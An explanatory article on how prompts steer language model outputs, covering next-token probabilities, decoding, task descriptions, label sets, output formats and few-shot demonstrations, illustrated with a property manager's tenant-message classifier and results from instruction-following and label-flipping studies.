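# Steering language models with task descriptions and few-shot examples, and why prompts give no guarantee

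## What a prompt does to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The output depends on the model's weights (billions of numbers set during training) and on the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt includes any standing instructions that an application's operator places before the user's messages (the system prompt), any worked examples, and the query.

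People who want a particular kind of answer from a language model usually start by changing the prompt, since that takes little effort and doesn't require changing the model's weights. Describing the task, listing the permitted answers and including a few worked examples can make the desired answer much more likely, but can't guarantee it, because of how a model generates text.

### From text to probabilities

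A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. An exponential is never zero, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, however small.

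Most answers are many tokens long, and the model produces them one at a time. Software appends each chosen token to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next one. Write *c* for the prompt and *y* for an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The last token is a special end marker. The length of an answer usually depends on when the model generates this marker, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

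The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.99, an eight-token answer has a probability of about 0.92, and one particular 200-token answer has a probability of about 0.13. This drop matters a good deal when only one exact string is acceptable, but less when many different wordings would do.

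The prompt *c* appears in every factor of the product, which is how it can steer the entire answer with the weights fixed. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, use the fragment "Albert Einstein was" as an example. "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all plausible next words. Put a few statements in front of it about Tesla the inventor, Newton the mathematician and Curie the chemist, and "physicist" pulls ahead. (Why a model's probabilities respond to examples like this is a matter of competing theories.)

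A probable answer is not necessarily correct. Training fits the model to a large body of text, and Aboulalaâ points out that the training objective does not take into account whether a statement is true. A probable answer is one that is typical for its context, so a good prompt is meant to create a context in which the typical answer is also correct.

### Choosing the tokens

The model calculates a distribution over possible next words, and a separate procedure called decoding chooses a word from it.

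One way to choose the next token is to sample from the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to cutting a line into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token, and throwing a dart at the line. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart can land on another, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

A setting called the temperature changes the probabilities of the tokens before the software picks one. The software divides every score by the temperature *T* before it applies the softmax. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at *T* = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. A low temperature therefore makes a likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. At any temperature above zero, every token still has some chance of being picked.

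That leftover probability adds up over a long text. Aboulalaâ calculates that if 3% of the probability at each step goes to implausible tokens, a sampled text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will build on that mistake in the rest of the text. Conversational services therefore tend to discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, which is the limit sampling approaches as the temperature falls towards zero. It can miss the most likely whole answer. Suppose a model should reply with a short piece of structured data that opens with a brace, but it gives "This" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and the brace 0.4. Many sentences could start with "This", and the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3, so that whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. After the brace, the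 rest is nearly fixed, with a probability of 0.9, so the structured reply has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding still opens with "This" and misses the structured reply, even though it is the most likely whole answer.

### The parts of a prompt

A property manager might want software to sort tenants' messages. Urgent messages should go to whoever is on call, and the rest can wait until the next working day. Another program will do the forwarding, so the sorting software's output has to be in a format that program can read. A common choice is JSON, a plain-text format that puts each piece of data in a named field.

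A prompt for this job has four parts.

| Part | What the tenant prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Task description | Decide whether a tenant's message needs someone to act today. |
| Label set | Use one of two labels, URGENT or ROUTINE. |
| Output format | Return only a JSON object with one field, named "label". |
| Demonstrations | "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling" → {"label": "URGENT"} <br> "Could I have a second key for the bike shed?" → {"label": "ROUTINE"} |

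The new message comes last, for instance "The boiler has gone out and we have a newborn here", and the desired answer is {"label": "URGENT"}. For the next tenant, the software keeps the four parts and swaps in the new message. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the reusable part a prompt template, and its first example is a similar template for sorting tweets into positive and negative.

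Their survey also lists components that the tenant prompt lacks, such as a role ("Pretend you are a shepherd") and instructions on style. Not every prompt needs a task description. A model given "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:" can produce the Spanish word because the single demonstration implies the task.

Researchers still build prompts in much this way. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a base prompt that, for one dataset, limited the answer to "True" or "False". Another version of the experiment added 100, 200 or 300 fixed demonstrations from the relevant dataset, far more than anyone would write by hand for the tenants.

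### Zero, one and few demonstrations

The standard vocabulary for counting demonstrations comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3, a model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, defined three settings, all with the weights fixed:

- Zero-shot: the model receives a description of the task in ordinary language and no demonstration.
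- One-shot: the model receives the description and one demonstration.
- Few-shot: the model receives as many demonstrations as fit into its context window, the maximum length of text it can process. For GPT-3 that was 2,048 tokens, or typically 10 to 100 demonstrations.

They called the effect of such text on the model's behaviour in-context learning, and left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. (They also used "prompt" more narrowly than most people do now. In "Translate English to French: llama", only "llama" was the prompt.)

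Some of their results for the largest model:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions (accuracy, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage in conversation (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions, factual questions (accuracy, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (accuracy, %) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
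| ARC Challenge, school science questions (accuracy, %) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

F1 is a score that gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. On TriviaQA, the few-shot result beat every model that was trained on the task and, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, it was well below the best specially trained system, which scored 90.7.

The size of the gain varies a lot between rows, and LAMBADA suggests one reason. The right answer there is always a single word that ends a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a model also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank at the end and included several solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose by about ten points. Accuracy was lower with one solved example than with none. Much of the benefit of the demonstrations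 here probably came from showing the form of the answer. They added almost nothing on the science questions, where that form was already clear.

These figures are now history. They describe a model with no training in following instructions, which put bare descriptions at a disadvantage.

### Training to follow instructions

GPT-3 was trained to predict ordinary text, which seldom looks like a task description followed by its answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suspected that this was why the model did so much better with demonstrations. They took a model of 137 billion weights, trained it further on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, with about ten phrasings each, and tested it only on types of task left out of this training. The new model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also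 beat few-shot GPT-3, with no demonstrations in its own prompts. When the researchers trained the model on the same tasks without the instructions, it did substantially worse on new ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT models soon added reinforcement learning, a further round of training that favours the outputs human raters prefer. Training of this kind, known as instruction tuning, is why a bare sentence such as the tenant prompt's task description now has so much effect on a model's output.

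FLAN's training prompts also included the label set. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues had computed the probability GPT-3 gave each permitted option and taken the highest, instead of letting the model write its answer. Wei and colleagues saw a weakness in this method, because a model may spread the probability of a positive answer over many phrasings and leave too little on the word "yes". So they appended the list of permitted answers to the question, as the tenant prompt does.

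Demonstrations still helped FLAN on every group of tasks, especially those with long or complex outputs. With recent models the gain is less dependable. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples helped little or not at all on mathematics problems that strong models already solve zero-shot. Instruction tuning does not always help either. It made FLAN's versions with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), all but one of the untuned models beat their tuned counterparts on a test of medical calculations when the prompt contained one worked example.

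### Other ways to change the output

Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning for one job typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more, and the change lasts, whereas a prompt affects only the current answer. The extra effort can improve results. On one hate-speech dataset, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports a score of 59.8 for a small model with a zero-shot prompt and 81.0 for the same model after fine-tuning. The model still scored 78.4 when the fine-tuning excluded that dataset. The researchers could not write a few-shot prompt that matched the zero-shot one. A property manager with several thousand sorted messages may want to consider fine-tuning.

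Activation steering changes a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, without changing its weights. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) recorded these states for text that showed a trait and for text that showed its opposite, took the average difference, and added a scaled copy of it at one layer while the model generated. A prompt also changes the internal states, but only through its text. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect is strong at some tokens and barely present at others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. That may be part of why such methods often do worse than prompting. However, Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, which imitates the uneven pattern, compared well with prompts on two benchmarks, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could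 match or beat prompting for the broadest kinds of behaviour, though it fell behind as the target became more specific.

Constrained decoding acts even later, when each token is chosen. Software excludes every token that would break a given grammar, such as the rules of JSON, and the next token is chosen from the rest. The tenant prompt includes a request for JSON, but without constrained decoding the model could still produce something else.

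With only a prompt, every possible answer keeps whatever probability the model gives it. Each tenant's message has a set of acceptable answers, perhaps just {"label": "URGENT"} and the same object with different spacing, and the chance that plain sampling produces one of them is the sum of *p*(*y* | *c*) over that set. How much does a given prompt raise that sum across the messages tenants really send, and what could anyone prove about an answer before the model generates it?

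## Describing the task, naming the labels and asking for a format

Suppose the property manager's software sends a chat model a tenant's message and nothing else: "The boiler has gone out and we have a newborn here." The model will probably reply to the tenant, perhaps with sympathy and advice about the pressure gauge. The software can't use that reply because it needs one of two labels in a JSON object. Without instructions, the model is very unlikely to produce exactly that output.

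Each written instruction makes some of the unusable answers less likely. The answers below are made up for illustration.

| The prompt contains | A likely answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | "I'm sorry to hear that. Is the pressure gauge below 1 bar?" | It answers the tenant. |
| Plus the task description | "Yes, someone should come out today, because the baby could get cold." | The judgement is right, but the next answer may use quite different words. |
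| Plus the label set | "URGENT. There is a newborn in the home." | The label is right, but the program can't read the extra text. |
| Plus the output format | {"label": "URGENT"} | Nothing. |

With all three instructions in the prompt, most of the probability should be on two short strings. The wrong one, {"label": "ROUTINE"}, has a permitted label and the right layout, so the label set and the format don't exclude it. Until the manager adds demonstrations, the choice between the two labels depends mostly on the task description.

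### What a description leaves open

Here is a harder message: "Hi, no rush at all, but there's been a faint smell of gas in the hallway since Sunday. Could someone have a look next time they're in the building? Thanks!" The prompt's task description is "Decide whether a tenant's message needs someone to act today." The answer is no if it depends on the tenant's own view, but yes if it depends on the danger.

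The description is underspecified, meaning it fits more than one rule for sorting messages, and the rules give different results for some of them. They give the same result for most messages, such as those about the leaking ceiling and the spare key, so the manager could try the prompt on a dozen ordinary messages and never notice the problem.

A model may well choose URGENT anyway, because text about gas leaks usually treats them as emergencies. But that answer comes from the model's training, and a different model, or a politer message about a less well-known danger, could produce the opposite label. A better description might be: "Choose URGENT if waiting until the next working day could endanger someone or seriously damage the building. Ignore the tenant's tone." This covers the gas leak but not a tenant who is locked out at nine in the evening, and the manager can only write a rule for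 that case after thinking of it.

Spelling out the criteria seems to help. In *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 500 writing tasks from the InfoBench benchmark, where each task comes with a list of yes-or-no questions for grading the answer. They had a model turn those questions into requirements and added the requirements to the prompt. For the task "Choose an appealing title for your post", the question "Is the generated text a post title?" became "Ensure the generated text is a post title". Average compliance rose for both of these models, from 81.9% to 91.6% for Mixtral 8x7B and from 82.6% to 91.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

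The test was generous because the prompt now contained the marking scheme. Another language model did the marking, and it agreed with two human annotators only about 80% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 96%. Still, the requirement about the title adds almost nothing to the original instruction, so part of the gain may come simply from listing requirements one by one. When Purpura and colleagues used software to reword, split, merge and reorder the requirements over several rounds, compliance rose by about another five points.

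### Whether the meaning of a description matters

A careful description is worth the effort only if the model's output depends on what the description means. In *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found some reason to doubt that it does. They asked two models with about 7 billion weights each to translate sentences, with four sample translations in each prompt. In one version, they chose two samples that shared words with the new sentence and two that had a similar grammatical structure. A line above each pair described it as having similar words or similar syntax.

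These lines improved the translations, but the translations also improved when the researchers swapped the two lines and, in most cases, even when they filled them with random nouns, as in "examples with similar nobody". Removing one line, or writing only "Examples:", usually reduced the gain. The gain seemed to come mostly from the layout.

Tang and colleagues then tried the random nouns on nine datasets of common-sense questions, logic, mathematics and questions with no known answer. When the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the version with random nouns matched or beat the plain version in 25 of 27 comparisons on three small models. With GPT-3.5, a more powerful model, the random nouns made almost no difference.

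The paper's translation prompts all kept an accurate instruction to translate. The nonsense went into lines about how the researchers had picked the samples, which nobody needs to know to translate a sentence. So despite the paper's subtitle, "Prompt Format Beats Descriptions", the experiment doesn't show that the property manager could replace "endanger someone" with random nouns and get the same labels.

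Other experiments test more directly whether the content of instructions matters. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The prompt's layout could not have supplied the replacement words, so the output must have depended on the content of the rules.

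Layout also seems to matter less with most newer models. In the unreviewed preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay, and presented the same rules as markdown with headings and bullets, as plain lines, as prose or as a table. None of the models did reliably better with markdown than with plain lines, and Qwen 35B did slightly worse, by up to 4.8 percentage points. Layout mattered more for Gemini Flash. With 80 rules, its compliance fell by 10.7 points when the rules were in prose instead of plain lines, and by 15 points when they were in a table. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules.

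### Why some labels start ahead

Listing the permitted labels concentrates probability on them, which is why Wei and colleagues put the options into FLAN's prompts. The labels still start with unequal probabilities, because they are also ordinary words, and some words are much more common than others in the training text.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured the effect with GPT-3 on DBPedia, a dataset of short texts divided equally among 14 topics. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The more common a topic's name was in ordinary text, the more often GPT-3 tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.67). They called this tendency common token bias.

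A label's position in the list can favour it, as can word frequency. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model chose labels near the top of a list more often than those further down. The labels in any demonstrations also influence the choice. In the tenant prompt, the phrase "act today" might favour URGENT before the model has processed any message, because the two often appear together.

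Zhao and colleagues measured this head start by replacing the input with something that had no content, such as "N/A", and looking at the probabilities of the labels. One of their prompts contained a negative and a positive film review as demonstrations, followed by "N/A" as the input to classify. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. For a label *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its probability for the real message and *e*ᵢ its probability for an empty one. The corrected value is:

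$$q_i = \frac{p_i / e_i}{\sum_j p_j / e_j}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels, so the results add up to one. Before applying the formula, the software takes only the values for the labels and rescales them to add up to one. If URGENT has 0.42 and ROUTINE has 0.18 for an empty message, they become 0.7 and 0.3.

Now suppose a real message gives URGENT 0.6 and ROUTINE 0.4.

| Label | Empty message | Real message | Real ÷ empty | Corrected |
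|---|---|---|---|---|
| URGENT | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| ROUTINE | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from URGENT to ROUTINE, because the message lowered the probability of URGENT below its starting value. With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for URGENT's original probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

The method worked well on the models of the time. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, it raised GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. It takes little extra computation, only a few more runs with empty inputs. Zhao and colleagues averaged three of these runs because even "N/A" may have associations of its own.

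The correction assumes that the labels should start equal, which made sense for test sets with balanced classes but may not for tenants' messages. If only one message in ten is urgent, the manager should multiply the ratio for URGENT by 0.1 and the other by 0.9 before rescaling them, which lowers the 0.39 for URGENT to about 0.07. The correction also doesn't reflect that missing a gas leak is far worse than sending someone out for nothing, which is a reason to choose URGENT even at a fairly low probability.

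These numbers come from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate instruction tuning, and the bias may be much larger or smaller in a current model. Anyone with access to the label probabilities can measure it by sending an empty message.

### Stating the syntax and the answer format

In one recent experiment, the output format made a bigger difference than any other part of the prompt. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested whether models could work out regular expressions, which are compact patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, *a*\* describes any number of a's in a row. The model received strings labelled 1 if they belonged to the set and 0 if they didn't, and had to produce a pattern that fitted exactly. After a wrong attempt, software added strings that the pattern had misclassified, and the model tried again.

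Every prompt contained a short instruction to infer the pattern from the strings. The researchers then added other parts and measured how often gpt-oss-120b succeeded at three levels of difficulty.

| Added to the short instruction | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Explanation of the input | 19.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Syntax and answer format | 71.4 | 33.3 | 23.8 |
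| Explanation of the input, syntax and answer format | 71.4 | 38.1 | 33.3 |
| The same, plus a request for reasoning | 71.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and a strategy | 85.7 | 38.1 | 38.1 |

Each figure comes from 21 runs, so one extra success adds 4.8 percentage points. The difference between 14.3% and 71.4% is 3 successes versus 15, which is hard to explain by luck. Most of the differences among the last four rows are only one or two runs, too small to rank those prompts safely.

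The required notation probably explains much of the effect. In most programming languages, "a or b" is written a|b, and a plus sign means repetition. Here, "a or b" was a + b, with spaces between the symbols, and the vertical bar was not allowed. A model could find the right pattern and still fail by writing it in the usual way. Liu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to invalid or unusable expressions.

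JSON is much more familiar than this notation, so the tenant prompt might gain less. But even a model that writes perfect JSON could just as naturally name the field "priority" or "urgency" when the forwarding program reads "label", so the prompt has to specify the name. Constrained decoding can then exclude malformed answers.

Asking for a format can also make a model less accurate at the task. Kutomanov's review of earlier research describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal that added rules about the form of the answer to other tasks. For one model, such a rule cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 93% to 27%. The manager should therefore check the labels again after adding a format, even if every answer is now valid JSON.

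### Many instructions at once

The tenant prompt contains few instructions. A working version might also cover messages in other languages, messages about two problems at once, and tenants who ask for a particular person. Prompts for larger applications can contain dozens of rules.

Researchers often study this with instructions that a program can check. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times, and puts at most three in a prompt. Later benchmarks put more instructions in a prompt, but Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, noticed that the tasks often became harder too, which obscured the effect of the number of instructions. They kept the task the same and added up to ten instructions for a text, or up to six for a piece of code. The share of texts that met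 every instruction fell steadily as instructions were added.

In that work, the measured success rate depended heavily on the method of checking. With ten instructions, Kutomanov reports a rate of 65.7% when a judge model checked the outputs and 21.3% when a program did. Purpura and colleagues also used a judge model, so their compliance rates may be too high.

Adding rules to a prompt lowers the chance that a model follows all of them, partly because of simple arithmetic. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all ten of ten rules in about 60% of its answers (0.95¹⁰). But models also get worse at following each rule as more are added.

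Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both effects in 15 models given one to twelve rules. One four-rule prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". With eight rules, the models followed any given rule about 41% of the time and all eight in 5.7% of answers. The chance of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

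Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The average of 41% multiplied by itself eight times is less than 0.1%. The figure of 5.7% is much higher, presumably because a few strong models account for most of the successes. Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed for only one or two more rules.

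Many of these rules are deliberately awkward. As the number of rules grew, compliance fell most for those that require keeping track of something throughout the answer, such as a word count. It fell much less for rules that require including a particular word or producing a JSON structure, which is encouraging for the tenant prompt.

Eliav's rules were easier. Five covered things like the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. The models could follow more of these rules, but not 80. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

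| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

A model can score low here and still follow most of the rules. If failures were independent and all the rules equally hard, Claude Sonnet 5's score of 23.8% at 40 rules would mean that it followed each one about 96.5% of the time. That may be fine for an essay, but an application in which every rule matters would fail about three times in four.

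Other benchmarks count the share of instructions followed, which gives higher scores. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them, though including a keyword is among the easiest instructions to follow. That record is probably out of date, because Arize, a software vendor, reran the test with newer models and reported a very large improvement in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*.

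Instructions from real applications are messier. The instructions for AI agents collected in *AGENTIF* (2025) averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. Compliance also declines during long conversations. In SEQUOR, another benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, it fell by more than 11% over 50 turns with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several at once.

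*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions was an important reason performance declined as their number grew. It can't be the only cause, because Vasileva's software discarded combinations that no answer could satisfy and performance still collapsed. But it is the cause that a prompt's author can most easily fix. If the property manager asks for "only a JSON object with one field" and later adds "briefly explain your decision", no answer can follow both instructions, so the manager has to delete one or add a second field for the explanation.

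## Few-shot examples and which parts of them matter

After a tenant writes in about being locked out at nine in the evening, the property manager can add a sentence about lockouts to the task description, or add the message to the prompt as an example labeled URGENT. Such an example may help for reasons besides showing the model a right answer. In one well-known experiment, demonstrations with random labels helped almost as much as correct ones. Later experiments found that wrong labels can do real harm, depending on the model and on how the labels are wrong.

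### What one example conveys

Here is one of the tenant prompt's demonstrations again: "Could I have a second key for the bike shed?" → {"label": "ROUTINE"}. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four things that an example like this can convey:

- The input-label mapping, or which label belongs to which input. A request for a spare key is ROUTINE.
- The kind of input. The messages are short, informal and about a building.
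- The label set. ROUTINE is one of the permitted answers.
- The layout. Each message comes first and its label follows, here as a JSON object.

Only the mapping from messages to labels depends on the labels being right. If the manager accidentally marks the message about the spare key URGENT and the one about the leaking ceiling ROUTINE, the examples still show what tenants' messages look like, which labels exist and where the answer goes.

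### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, including GPT-3. They used each model in two ways, which is why the paper counts 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the demonstrations and the new input. The channel method works backwards and picks the label that makes the input most probable:

$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_y \, p(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, x) \qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_y \, p(x \mid \text{demonstrations}, y)$$

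Here *x* is the new input and *y* is a label from the permitted set. The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, and the prompts usually contained 16 demonstrations. Because of limited resources, the researchers tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six datasets.

They then changed one aspect of the demonstrations at a time. The examples in the middle column apply the same changes to the tenant prompt.

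| Change to the demonstrations | In the tenant prompt | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the permitted set | The leaking ceiling might be ROUTINE | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Unrelated text as the inputs | A sentence about an election is URGENT | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups |
| Random English words as the labels | The leaking ceiling is "lantern" | Direct method: 5 to 16 points lower than with random permitted labels. Channel method: 0 to 2 points lower |
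| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | A list of messages and no answers | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on the classification tasks and 1.7 on the multiple-choice tasks. The label set mattered much more for the direct method than for the channel method, probably because the direct method requires the model to produce the label. In the channel method, the label is already part of the text.

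Keeping the layout of the examples could preserve much of their benefit even when their content was mostly wrong. With the direct method, MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 95% of its gain from the examples on classification tasks when each example paired a random sentence from an unrelated source with a random label from the permitted set. It did significantly worse when the examples contained only labels.

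Correct labels are still worth using in a prompt. Random labels are often right by chance. With two possible labels, about eight of the 16 demonstrations stay correct, and the wrong ones don't consistently follow a different rule. Under the direct method, three of the models did no better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly make them worse. Some drops were also much larger than the average. On a set of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points; GPT-J is a model with 6 billion weights.

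Min and colleagues took their results to mean that the models had already learned most of the mapping in training. A model can associate a glowing review with "positive" without any examples, and the examples mainly help it apply that association. On this view, in-context learning may fail when a task needs a mapping the model did not learn in training.

That could matter to the property manager if, for example, the building has a night porter with spare keys, so a lockout there is ROUTINE. A model is unlikely to have learned this rule from ordinary text, and it can't infer the rule from the label set and the layout. The prompt has to supply it, through correct examples or a sentence in the task description.

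### Flipped labels

A harder test is to make every label wrong in the same way. In a sentiment task, for example, positive reviews get the label NEG and negative ones get POS. Unlike random labels, these labels follow a consistent rule, but one that reverses their normal meaning.

Min and colleagues tried demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels, though it was still better than with no demonstrations. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations. In a reply called *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that reversed labels substantially reduced classification performance. According to Min and colleagues, the reply estimated the effect of random labels by interpolating between results for correct and reversed labels, whereas their own experiment drew labels at random.

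Two papers from 2023 tested whether a model can learn the reversed rule at all. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues) found that very large models could eventually adopt flipped labels but smaller ones could not. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth) found that examples in the prompt could not overcome the influence of associations from training. Krishna Kumar (2025) summarises both papers in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*.

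Krishna Kumar then tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks, and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. But this rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, and no answer can, because those two labels are always different. The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

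The accuracy figures in the same paper are more useful. In a task with two labels, any answer that doesn't match the true label must match the flipped one. The table shows results for SST-2, a set of film reviews, with eight demonstrations in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy with correct examples (%) | Accuracy with flipped examples (%) | Answers that follow the flipped examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
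| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 37.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 81.6 | 18.4 |

A model that ignored the examples would score about 92% in the middle column, and one that applied the flipped rule equally well would score about 8%. These models scored in between. The base version of Llama's accuracy fell from 83.4% with two flipped examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, at which point it gave the flipped label more often than not. Its accuracy was still dropping when the experiment stopped, so it is hard to say whether it would have fully adopted the rule with more examples.

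The flipped examples also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which told the model to classify the sentiment of a review as POS or NEG. A model that kept using the ordinary meanings was following the instruction, so its answers don't show that it couldn't learn the flipped labels.

The models had more trouble when there were more than two labels. In AG News, the four-category news dataset, the demonstrations shifted each label by one place, so that world news became SPORTS, sport became BUSINESS and so on. The instruction-tuned Llama followed this rule in only 20.8% of its answers, below the 25% expected from guessing, and gave the true label in 43.9%. The examples disrupted the usual mapping without replacing it. Eight examples give an average of two per category, which may be too few.

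In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) repeated much of Min and colleagues' experiment with seven small models (1 to 1.5 billion weights) and up to 32 examples. The share of correct labels clearly affected the results, which they say contradicts the earlier finding. When no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples made the results worse.

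They also flipped the labels consistently and counted the flipped label as correct. All seven models did better with these demonstrations than without any, so even very small models can partly learn a reversed rule. However, a model that kept to the ordinary labels would score badly on this test, so a model could improve a lot without learning the rule well.

This suggests that a single mistake among the tenant prompt's examples may do little damage, while the same mistake repeated across them could do a lot. If a label has a special meaning in one building, the manager should explain that meaning in the task description as well as show it in the examples. A different name, such as CALL_PORTER, may be better still because it would fit the lockout rule more naturally than ROUTINE.

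### The number of examples

Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few examples. In Min and colleagues' tests, four examples worked much better than none, and going beyond eight added little. Wang, Tse and Zhu also saw results mostly level off after eight. This makes sense if the examples mainly show the label set and the layout, because a model doesn't need many examples to learn those.

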